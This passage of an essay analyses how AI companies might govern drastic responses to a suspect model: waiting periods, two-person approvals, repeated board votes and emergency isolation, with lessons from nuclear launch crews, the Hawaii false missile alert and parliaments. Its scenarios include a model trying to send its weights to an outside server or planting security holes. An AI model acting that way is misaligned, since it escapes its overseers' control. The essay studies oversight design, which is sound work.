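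Consumer law relies on the customer to act. American buyers who sign a contract at their front door generally have three business days to cancel, but the law professor Jeff Sovern reported in 2014 that they rarely do. Most buyers might be happy, not know about the right, or find cancelling a nuisance, or salespeople might behave better because the right exists. In the internet experiment, by contrast, an email took responders straight to the decision page, and about 93 percent of those with an unequal offer returned to it. Managers are likewise more likely to reconsider an order if somebody asks them about it again than if they merely have the right to withdraw it.

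### Boards and incident teams

None of this evidence comes from a board of directors or an incident team. The players in the experiments were mostly students who decided alone, about small sums, and they were probably angry, whereas people who think a model is escaping are afraid. Anger at a single bad offer can fade in ten minutes because nothing renews it, but an incident team may receive a new alert every few minutes.

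Groups may also use the time differently. A director with private doubts may learn during the wait that two others share them. But directors can also persuade each other that they were right, and once a director has defended a dismissal in front of colleagues, changing sides is embarrassing. Experienced people may gain less from waiting. In the internet experiment, the difference between the first answers of cash players and lottery players came almost entirely from people who did badly on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind. A board of careful thinkers might therefore respond less to a change in conditions, although the test is weak evidence of how they would behave when frightened.

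An incident team has an advantage over a lone decider because its members change shifts. Someone who arrives after six hours of sleep and reads the logs from the beginning brings both calm and a fresh perspective. A company could design its waiting period around shift changes by requiring at least one person who was absent when the alarm went off to review the order.

A very short pause also adds little expected loss, only about 0.04 for ten minutes of unprotected waiting under the earlier invented figures. A ten-minute pause is worth having if it prevents even a small share of mistaken deletions, unless the full harm would occur within those ten minutes.

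AI companies have too few real incidents to learn how waiting periods affect their staff's decisions. They could learn more from drills in which half the teams face a simulated alarm with a mandatory one-hour wait and the other half face the same alarm without one. In some drills, the scenario should include the danger that the alarm signals, because otherwise doing nothing will always look like the right choice.

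### How waiting periods fail

A wait can prolong a real danger, and it can also change how the other side behaves. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, the most profitable offer was 5 euros when responders answered at once and only 1 euro when they had to wait. Everyone knew the rules in advance, and proposers made somewhat more offers of 0 or 1 euro when there was a wait, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A chief executive who expects directors to cool down might similarly be more willing to overstep.

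People who learn of a pending decision can also organise against it. A leader's allies can collect signatures, and customers who hear that a service may close can start to leave. If the news reaches the press, directors may confirm the decision to avoid looking weak, or abandon it to stop the bad publicity, without having judged the original evidence any better. Secrecy reduces this problem but also excludes people who may know something useful, so a long wait is particularly hard to manage when the decision is about a leader.

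A waiting period can fail unnoticed if the reviewers do nothing. A fixed period makes this easy because it ends whether or not anyone has read the logs. Wang notes that a wait can last for a set time or until the company meets some condition. A condition gives people a reason to do the work, but also a reason to declare it finished too early. Combining the two is safer. The rule would name the checks and the person responsible for them, and the company could act only after the checks were complete and a minimum time had passed. If the checks were unfinished at the deadline, the hold would continue and the case would go to someone else.

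A waiting period may also make the first decision worse. Oechssler and colleagues avoided this by not telling responders about their second chance until they had answered. A company's managers would know the rule, and some might order a deletion without much thought because they expected to have five days to reconsider. If everyone then treated the first order as final, the wait would give false comfort without improving the decision.

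### Waiting before a step forward

The waiting periods that AI companies and governments have discussed in 2026 mostly delay the use or release of a more capable model, rather than an intervention to stop one.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the full passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

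Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it inadequate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei said the period could grow over time. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also stressed that Anthropic was acting proactively and not in response to an incident or a credible concern about one.

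A wait of this kind is much easier to justify than a wait before an intervention. The company isn't taking the risky step during the delay, so it doesn't need to build an isolated network to make the delay safe. The main drawbacks are slower research and the possibility that a less careful competitor gets ahead. Waiting can still make things less safe if the new model would help defend against an existing danger, which is why Wang includes an emergency exception.

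The proposal would cause only a limited delay because researchers could continue with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months, and that 14 days would postpone it by about four weeks. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

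The same model shows how easily a company can delay the wrong activity. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A two-week limit on using each new model for that research would delay those capabilities more than a single six-week delay to training.

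In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says the purpose of slowing down is to give work on preventing risks time to keep up. The delay is for gathering information and preparing, not for calming people down, so the value of the 60 to 90 days depends on how people use them. Wang would use the time for safety testing, with a minimum that starts at perhaps ten days and might rise to 90. More capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory.

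In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would instead require the developer to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users would probably find problems that a testing team would miss, but they would also be exposed to those problems, and a dangerous capability might cause harm before anyone noticed it. Public release would therefore work better as a second stage than as a first.

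Under these proposals, a company can use the model once the waiting period ends, even if the tests went badly, unless another rule prevents it. Amodei separately proposes that the government be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Without that power, officials would have time to discover a danger but no way to act on it.

The United States has come close to that arrangement. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to identify these models. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

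This is a testing window, not a mandatory waiting period, and developers can offer anywhere from zero to thirty days. Because the window is defined by the planned release, it doesn't guarantee any set amount of time after training ends. The order expressly gives officials no authority to require a licence or approval for new models.

The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary also suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. But even if a developer felt it had to take part, this order would not stop it from releasing the model after giving officials the full 30 days, whatever they had found.

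## Two-person rules and second approvals

A second approval brings in someone else and can take seconds, whereas a waiting period usually has the same people reconsider their own decision. The best-known example of a second approval is the American nuclear missile launch crew, whose officers check much less than people often assume.

### What a missile crew checks

Minuteman missiles stand in underground silos, and a crew of two officers controls a group of them from a separate bunker. If the president orders a launch, it goes roughly like this:

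1. The officers receive a coded order.
2. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
3. They compare the code in the order with a sealed code, and both must agree that the two match.
4. Each officer puts a launch key into a separate console, and they turn the keys at the same moment.
5. Another crew does the same, or an airborne command centre sends the second "vote".

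The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the switches in one Cold War bunker were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't turn both keys. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes the Air Force's stated aim of keeping a lone individual from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon.

A single crew can't block an authorised launch either, because several other control centres can override it, according to Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*. The Air Force also screens its crews, partly to remove people who might launch without an order or might not turn their keys when ordered to.

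The crew therefore verifies only that an order is authentic, and nobody besides the president has to agree that it is wise. The president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with this authority, and some members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it.

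An AI company that wants a second approval has to decide what the second person should check. Suppose a chief executive orders engineers to delete a model. An engineer who only confirms that the order came from the chief executive will stop an impostor or a rogue employee, but not a chief executive who is acting out of fear. To prevent a mistake made in panic, the second person needs to see the evidence and have the authority to refuse.

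### Banks, computer systems and the EU AI Act

Banks use a rule called maker-checker, where one employee enters a payment and a different employee approves it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and the checker may notice a wrong amount.

Multi-party authorisation is the computing equivalent of the two-person rule. Amazon's cloud service, for example, lets a customer choose which operations to protect and who belongs to the approval team. When somebody requests a protected operation, the system notifies the team, and the operation runs only if enough members, such as three out of five, approve it within a time limit. One unreachable person therefore can't block the operation, as they could with the missile crew's two keys. An AI company could protect the command that erases a model's weights in the same way, or split the key to its stored weights between several people.

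The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Under Article 14(5), whose wording Blue Note Logic reproduces, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where European or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken identification in these areas can deprive someone of their freedom, so the exception may remove the second check in some of the cases where it would be most useful.

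The rule covers only decisions to act on a match. An operator who thinks the system has identified the wrong person can ignore the result without asking anyone. This asymmetry makes wrongful action rarer but lets more correct matches go unused. Any second approval involves the same tradeoff.

### What a second reviewer does to the errors

Suppose two reviewers examine the alarm about the model that may be planting security holes. Each wrongly confirms 10 percent of false alarms and wrongly clears 10 percent of real dangers, and their mistakes are independent.

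Suppose two reviewers judge whether a model is dangerous enough to delete, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If both must approve the deletion, a safe model is deleted only when both are wrong, which has a 1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1). But a dangerous model is kept if either reviewer is wrong, which has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either reviewer can order the deletion alone, the chance of deleting a safe model rises to 19 percent and the chance of keeping a dangerous one falls to 1 percent.

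Real reviewers read the same logs, have similar training and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if the second reviewer copied the first reviewer's decision half the time and judged independently the other half. The chance that both confirm the same false alarm would then be 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5 percent.

| Who must confirm the danger | Reviewers' mistakes | False alarms acted on | Real dangers missed |
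|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | – | 10% | 10% |
| Both | Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Either | Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Both | Correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either | Correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed whole organisations in this way. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones, so the better design depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

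In the earlier invented example, the chance of real danger was 0.3, and the losses were 100 for a wrongful deletion and 500 for a missed danger. With one reviewer, the expected loss from mistakes is 22. It rises to 29.2 if both reviewers must confirm the danger, and falls to 14.8 if either can order the deletion. With these figures, requiring a second approval for deletion would make the company worse off if the model went back into service whenever the reviewers disagreed.

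If the two reviewers disagree, the company could keep the model isolated instead of returning it to service. Both reviewers would have to agree before the company deleted the model or released it from isolation. If they disagreed, the model would stay isolated for another five days while a third reviewer, also wrong 10 percent of the time, made the decision. The expected loss, including the longer hold, would be about 8, or about 15 if the first two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5. A second approval is therefore much more useful when the company can keep the model safely isolated during a disagreement.

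### One person to stop, several to restart or destroy

These figures support an asymmetric rule under which any one authorised person may stop or isolate a model, but several must agree to restart or delete it. OpenAI's proposal to let each of several senior managers veto a training run follows the same logic. A mistaken stop does little harm if colleagues soon lift it, but a mistaken restart can put a dangerous model back into operation, and a mistaken deletion is permanent.

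The main drawback is that the more people can stop a model, the more often somebody will stop it needlessly. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the person with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone, so the group acts too often. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

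In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose a harmful action has a true value one standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the errors) below zero. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

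Vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, and *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies the point to a panel of reviewers who can each censor a post. A company that lets anyone stop a model and requires everyone to approve a restart would have this problem at both steps. If five people each independently see danger in 10 percent of harmless incidents, at least one will stop a harmless model 41 percent of the time. A unanimous vote to restart a harmless model would fail equally often.

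A commenter on the *Heckler's Veto* post suggests that the reviewers vote. Bostrom and colleagues also favour majority voting in many cases, because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the most extreme one. If three of the five reviewers can approve a restart, the panel will keep a harmless model stopped less than 1 percent of the time and restart a dangerous one just as rarely. Requiring four approvals cuts restarts of a dangerous model to about one in 2,200, but keeps a harmless one stopped 8 percent of the time. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, so a real panel would do worse.

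People could also adjust for the curse individually. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54 standard deviations. For four people, the threshold is 1. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that people who can each block a project should likewise raise their estimate of its benefits. These adjustments make sense for an irreversible act, but they are risky for a stop button. If everyone holds back because somebody else could press it, nobody may stop a real danger. It would be safer to let people stop the AI model on moderate evidence and review the stop quickly.

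Staff also may not overuse a stop power. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that those who did so anyway have often done great good. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference. An engineer who stops an expensive training run may anger colleagues and damage their own career, so a company could easily get too few stops even if hundreds of people had the power.

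Armstrong's broader reply is that later checks often catch one person's mistake. A researcher can advance a doubtful drug candidate because years of testing will follow. The curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated areas, and Armstrong thinks future AI involves all three. The vote on whether to restart is a later check on a stop, but there is no later check on a deletion.

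### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent people across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency had been running a drill at a change of shift, and one officer sent the live alert.

The drill began with a recorded message that contained both "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The officer later reported hearing only the second phrase and believing the attack was real. According to the state's official inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the officer opened a menu that listed a test alert and a real one, chose the real one, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

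That confirmation added no independent check, because it came from the same person with the same mistaken belief. Everyone else on duty had understood that this was a drill. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony from the Federal Communications Commission, McGinnis (2018) concluded that requiring a second warning officer to sign off would have prevented the alert. The day supervisor might also have caught the mistake, but had misunderstood which shift would run the drill and was out of the room.

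The staff learned of the mistake almost at once, but the correction took 38 minutes:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, and the warning centre confirms to a caller that it is false |
| 8:10 | The state's top military officer confirms with the US Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further broadcasts but sends no all-clear |
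| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:26 | An official phones FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and can't get through |
| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the state can send a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The agency had no all-clear message ready. Its planners had already noticed this, and Oliveira found that the delay would not have happened if the agency had prepared one during the previous two months. Officials also believed they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction, although the state had the authority to send one itself. They were in effect seeking a second approval that no rule required, from an office that was hard to reach.

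Even the limited cancellation at 8:13 nearly stalled. A colleague told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, but the officer did not respond, so another employee took the mouse and canceled it. If the software had required the original sender to agree, the alert might have kept going out.

On the day of its false missile alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced that two people would now have to activate and verify both tests and real alerts, and that staff could use a new command to cancel an alert within seconds. A two-person rule makes a false alert less likely, but applying it to cancellations would slow down corrections. Oliveira recommended enforcing the rule with a supervisor's password and adding a ready-made all-clear message to the menu.

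Even a fast correction needs a check, because a false all-clear during a real attack could be worse than a false alert. In Hawaii that check took about three minutes. The safer procedure also requires the agency to have two qualified people on duty at all times. The agency had four vacancies in the warning centre, and a missing second officer could delay the warning during a real attack.

The equivalent at an AI company would be to let any one authorised person cancel a deletion in progress. The model would stay isolated, so a mistaken cancellation would do little harm as long as the isolation held. Putting the model back into service is a separate decision and should still need several approvals.

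Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the false Hawaii alert had damaged the credibility of later warnings. Staff who have sat through several needless halts may similarly respond more slowly to the next one, which is another reason to review each stop quickly and explain its cause.

### When the second approval is a formality

In practice, second approvals fail mostly because the second person goes along with the first. If the second reviewer in the earlier example copied the first nine times out of ten, the pair would confirm 9.1 percent of false alarms, compared with 10 percent for one reviewer alone, even though the company's records would show that two people had checked.

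Several approvers can all make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. The payment required approval from three people, and all three approved it with the same wrong idea of which boxes on the screen would keep the rest of the money inside the bank. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but did not show how much.

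Repetition makes this worse. Hawaii's warning staff had completed the missile checklist 26 times before the false alert, and Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that six of the agency's missile drills were in the preceding eight days. The Federal Communications Commission concluded that such frequent drills, combined with poor safeguards, had made a false alert more likely. Staff at AI companies who rehearse a deletion or a halt on the live system will learn to click through its screens. Companies should therefore run any such rehearsals on a separate practice system, as Oliveira recommended for Hawaii.

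The second person also has to be able to spot a mistake, which the Air Force requires of both people in its two-person teams. In Hawaii, colleagues of the officer who sent the alert told the inquiry that they were uncomfortable having the officer on a two-person team, and that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. A rule that accepts any two people on duty would have let that officer be the one checking someone else's decisions.

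A second approval can fail because of rank as well as incompetence. A junior engineer with full access to the evidence will still find it hard to refuse if the chief executive asks them to approve a deletion on the spot. The second approver for a drastic step should report to someone other than the first person, such as the board, and should not need the first person's goodwill for a promotion.

A reviewer who reads a colleague's conclusion before the logs will tend to look for support for it. It would be better for each reviewer to read the raw logs and write down a judgment before seeing the other's, much as Article 14(5) requires separate verification. The confirmation screen should also name the act and its consequences. Oliveira wanted Hawaii's prompt to ask whether the user was sure about sending a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert", and a deletion prompt could name the model and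 state how many copies would remain.

A company can test whether its second approvers are checking requests by occasionally sending them one they ought to reject, with the dangerous command disabled. If they approve most of these tests, the company effectively has one reviewer. A low rejection rate for genuine requests is much weaker evidence of poor checking, because the people making the requests may simply be careful. The tests should be rare and varied enough that approvers can't recognise them, and drastic requests should be rare enough that approving them doesn't become a habit.

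## Repeated votes and legislative readings

Parliaments more often ask the same people to decide again than bring in a new person as a second approver. Asking the same people again helps only if something has changed since they first decided.

### The three readings of a bill

In the UK House of Commons, a bill's first reading is a formality. A clerk reads out the title and the House orders the text to be printed, without debate. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's general principles and vote on whether it should go further. This usually happens at least two weekends later, according to UK Parliament's *Second reading (Commons)*, so people have time to read the bill. A committee then goes through it clause by clause, and the House can make more amendments at report stage. At third reading, MPs briefly debate the text, which they can no longer amend, and vote to accept or reject it.

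MPs vote on a whole bill twice. At second reading they decide whether its aim is worth pursuing, and at third reading whether the text is a good way to pursue it. A board that is thinking about deleting a model could similarly vote first on whether the evidence justifies deletion, and later on a written plan that lists the copies to erase and the records to keep.

Most of the waiting comes before the final vote. UK Parliament's *Third reading (Commons)* explains that third reading usually follows report stage on the same day, which leaves almost no time to reconsider. The House of Lords normally waits three sitting days between the two stages.

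A second vote catches very few mistakes when the same people vote on the same evidence in the same mood, because they tend to repeat their errors. By a bill's third reading, MPs usually know more than they did at the start, since the committee has studied the details and the public may have reacted. The Open University's *How does bill move through parliament* notes that press coverage and campaigns often begin around second reading.

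A second vote also tends to stop decisions that passed narrowly. Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to delete a model, and each director has a one-in-five chance of switching sides before voting again.

| First vote for deletion | Chance that the second vote confirms it |
|---|---|
| 4–3 | 63% |
| 5–2 | 81% |
| 6–1 | 92% |
| 7–0 | 97% |

If directors switch at random, the second vote stops right decisions as often as wrong ones. It helps only if directors are more likely to abandon a wrong decision than a right one, which requires them to learn something or calm down between votes. The figures also assume that directors change their minds independently, but a board that voted 7–0 in a shared panic might reverse itself completely once the panic passed.

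### Why the timing of a decision matters

Rules about when a legislature may act can prevent panic. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that such rules can also reduce "agency problems", where people who act on others' behalf serve themselves instead, and "deliberative pathologies", the ways group decision-making goes wrong.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution deals with an agency problem by delaying any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election of representatives. Members can still vote for a raise calmly and after careful thought, but voters get a chance to remove them before it takes effect.

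Gersen and Posner also point out that timing affects who gains and who loses from a law, because it determines when the law's benefits and burdens arrive. Likewise, if a company keeps a suspect model in service between two votes, a longer interval favors the people who profit from the model over the people it might harm.

Delaying when a difficult reform takes effect can also win over lawmakers who would reject it if it took effect immediately. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* builds on a proposal by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal for "sunrise" rules, under which controversial laws take effect later. A chief executive might similarly accept a removal procedure that starts next year more readily than one that directors could use next week.

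### Constitutions that make parliaments wait

Italy requires each chamber of parliament to adopt a constitutional amendment twice, at least three months apart. The interval gives members time to reconsider and opponents time to organise. The second vote needs a majority of all members, not just of those present. Under Article 138 (Electoral Tribunal of Mexico translation), 500,000 voters, five regional councils or one-fifth of the members of either chamber can then demand a referendum. They cannot do so if two-thirds of each chamber approved the amendment in the second vote.

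In 2016 Italian voters rejected a constitutional reform that both chambers of parliament had approved twice. Many were also voting against the prime minister, but the result still suggests that a second vote by the same legislators is a poor way to find out what the public thinks.

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must adopt a constitutional amendment twice in identical wording, with a general election in between, so a newly elected parliament casts the second vote. According to the Riksdag's *The Constitution*, the rule should prevent hasty decisions that limit people's rights, and it lets voters choose members who share their view of the proposal. In May 2026 the Riksdag gave its first approval to amendments that would protect the right to abortion and let the state withdraw citizenship from some people with dual nationality.

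Sweden accepts broad agreement instead of a delay for some rules. The Riksdag can change the main provisions of the Riksdag Act, which governs its procedures, with two votes separated by an election or with a single vote. The single vote needs the support of three-quarters of those voting and more than half of all members.

A supermajority requirement, meaning any threshold above a simple majority, is a good defence against a narrow majority that abuses its power, but a weaker one against panic, because a frightened parliament may be almost unanimous. Albert (2019), in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, notes that even an extraordinary supermajority may collapse soon after it forms, particularly if a crisis produced it. A company worried about panic should therefore care more about the interval between votes than about the size of the majority.

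Under Article 67 of Germany's constitution, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can dismiss the chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. Forty-eight hours must pass between the motion and the vote. This gives absent members time to return and parties time to talk to their own members, so the chancellor's opponents can't win by surprise. The delay is also short enough that the country doesn't have to wait months for the result.

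Requiring a successor prevents parties that agree only on their dislike of the chancellor from leaving the country without a government. The Bundestag has removed one chancellor this way, replacing Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl in 1982. But a majority that wants the chancellor gone may be unable to act because it can't agree on a replacement.

### Laws passed in days

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) examined what happens when the UK Parliament shortens the usual intervals between a bill's stages. The committee compared a fast-tracked bill to an express train that makes all the normal stops with less time between them. It listed over 30 such bills from the previous 20 years, which the law professor David Miers estimated was less than 5 percent of all bills.

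Witnesses generally accepted that Parliament sometimes has to act quickly. The committee was concerned about the quality of rushed laws, how well members could scrutinise them, and whether affected groups could comment in time. It also discussed the pressure on ministers to be seen to do something, and the temptation to add non-urgent measures to an urgent bill.

The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a notorious example of fast-tracked legislation, passed the Commons in a day. According to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, the committee thought ministers had hurried it to appear to act quickly. The Act banned four types of dog and made it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control in a public place, but that offence didn't cover attacks inside the owner's home.

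In 2009 a relative's pit bull, a type banned under the Dangerous Dogs Act, killed four-year-old John Paul Massey at his grandparents' house. MPs were still debating how to fix the law four years later (Hansard 2013), and Parliament extended the offence of having a dangerously out-of-control dog to private property only in 2014. A rushed law can therefore keep its faults for a long time, because legislators turn to other matters once the alarm has passed. Allcock and Campbell, in *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act*, studied court cases from 1992 to 2019 and concluded that the Act had improved but was still "legally and ethically flawed".

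A normal timetable might have exposed the gap, since postal workers and their unions would have had more time to point it out. But slower procedures don't guarantee good laws. Parliament passed the poll tax at ordinary speed in 1988 and replaced it within five years.

Haste worked better with the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, which Parliament passed in three days so that the government could nationalise Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank. Much of the deliberation had already happened. Ministers had spent about five months looking for a private buyer, and people had argued publicly about nationalisation for much of that time. The Act's takeover powers lasted only a year, and the government used them again for another failing bank, Bradford & Bingley. Parliament then passed a permanent law on failing banks in 2009.

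Haste also seems less risky when the decision is simple. In 2017 the committee was less worried than usual about a fast-tracked bill on leaving the European Union because it was short and simple, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords Constitution Committee warns EU withdrawal bill should not set fast-tracking precedent*. An order to delete a model can be even shorter, but nobody can undo a deletion the way Parliament can repeal a bad law.

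Exceptions can become routine even when each one must be justified. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010) reports that the government had agreed by January 2010 to explain and justify each request to fast-track a bill. Yet in 2019 the committee called the routine fast-tracking of laws for Northern Ireland "constitutionally unacceptable". A company that lets its board skip a second vote should probably require more than a written explanation, such as consent from someone outside the board.

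### Formalities, blocking and entrenchment

Critics of repeated votes argue that the second one often becomes a formality. When Sweden adopted major constitutional changes in 2010, The Local reported very little public debate, which some people attributed to broad agreement between the parties. When nobody opposes a change, people have little reason to look for faults between the votes. A defender could reply that a second vote takes little effort when everyone agrees and is still available when they don't. That reply is less convincing for a board with no organised opposition, so such a board should ask somebody to prepare the case against the decision before the second vote.

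Repeated stages also give opponents more chances to block a decision. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes how a few opponents in the Commons can talk for so long that a popular bill from an individual MP runs out of time. Deadlines can have a similar effect. In 1987, Canadian leaders negotiated the Meech Lake Accord, a package of constitutional changes that they treated as needing approval from the federal parliament and all ten provinces within three years. Eight provinces with almost 95 percent of the population approved it, but the package failed because the other two didn't approve it in time. Albert suggests that the deadline may have encouraged them to withhold approval, because each missing vote became more valuable as time ran out.

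Fasone (2019) argues that delaying tactics can protect minorities from an overbearing majority but can also paralyse a legislature, especially under a divided, minority or coalition government. One solution is to let opponents delay a bill only for a limited time. Under the UK's Parliament Act, for example, the Lords can reject most bills, but the Commons can override a rejection by passing the bill again in the next session, at least a year after its original second reading in the Commons. *In Defense of Filibustering* argues that a well-designed right to obstruct protects minorities better than a supermajority rule does.

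A supermajority rule has no such time limit. Callander and Krehbiel describe how policy can drift away from what citizens want when the world changes and the legislature can't gather enough votes to respond. Sweden has recently been debating this tradeoff. In October 2025 the Riksdag gave its first approval to a rule that would require two-thirds of all members to support a constitutional amendment in the second vote. ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy* presents the reform as a response to democratic backsliding in Europe. An opinion article in The Conservative objects that it would also protect the political ideas already in the constitution.

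Whether an AI company should require a supermajority depends on what happens when the vote fails. A two-thirds requirement for deleting a suspect model does little damage if the model stays isolated, but the same requirement for dismissing a chief executive may keep a dangerous person in power. The higher threshold therefore suits the irreversible step much better than the hold before it. A board could also require a larger majority each time it extends a hold, as some constitutions do for states of emergency.

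### What a small board can copy

A board can easily require two votes on the same written text with a fixed interval between them, but it should also specify whose votes count. Vermeule's *Absolute Voting Rules* contrasts the US Congress, where a majority of those present and voting can approve a law, with the legislatures of California and Minnesota, which require a majority of all elected members. On a board of seven with a quorum of four, three directors could order a deletion under the Congress rule, but the stricter rule would require four. However, under the stricter rule an absent director in effect votes no, so allies of a chief executive could block a dismissal by staying away.

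Supermajority rules also work unevenly on small boards. On a board of three, a two-thirds requirement is the same as a simple majority. On a board of five, it means four votes, so two directors can block a decision.

Some constitutional rules about timing would work well at a company. Albert notes that Spain forbids starting a constitutional amendment during a war or state of emergency. A company could likewise forbid changes to its deletion and dismissal rules during an incident, so that frightened or self-interested people can't remove the safeguards before acting. Estonia bars new amendment attempts on the same issue for a year after a proposal fails. A company shouldn't copy that rule for safety decisions unless new evidence can reopen the question immediately.

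A board could usefully adapt Germany's rule by requiring any motion to dismiss the chief executive to name an interim replacement who has agreed to serve. It would still need the power to suspend the chief executive without naming anyone, since searching for a successor takes time and may reveal the plan. Company law often requires notice of board meetings, which serves some of the same purposes as the 48-hour wait.

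The public parts of the legislative process are much harder to copy. A parliament publishes its bills, so thousands of outsiders can look for mistakes, and opposition parties gain votes by finding them. A board usually can't publish evidence about a model's hacking abilities or accusations against its chief executive. The closest substitute is probably an outside evaluator who sees the evidence in confidence and reports to the directors between votes.

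A board has no general election between its two votes either. Outside trustees could appoint a new director before the second vote, but that might take weeks, and a chief executive with influence over the appointment could use that influence to save their job.

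## Emergency powers: acting first and ratifying later

Holding two votes takes too long if the harm will happen before the voters can meet. Many constitutions therefore let one person act immediately, with the second decision made afterward.

### How ratification works

At an AI company, an emergency power with ratification might work like this:

1. A monitor records a model trying to send its weights to an outside server. This event is the trigger.
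2. The rules let the engineer on duty cut the model off from the network, but not erase it.
3. The engineer isolates the model at once without asking anyone.
4. A committee of the board has 72 hours to approve or reject the isolation.
5. If the committee hasn't approved it by then, the engineer's authority lapses automatically.
6. Someone who took no part in the incident later checks whether the trigger was real and whether the engineer stayed within the limits.

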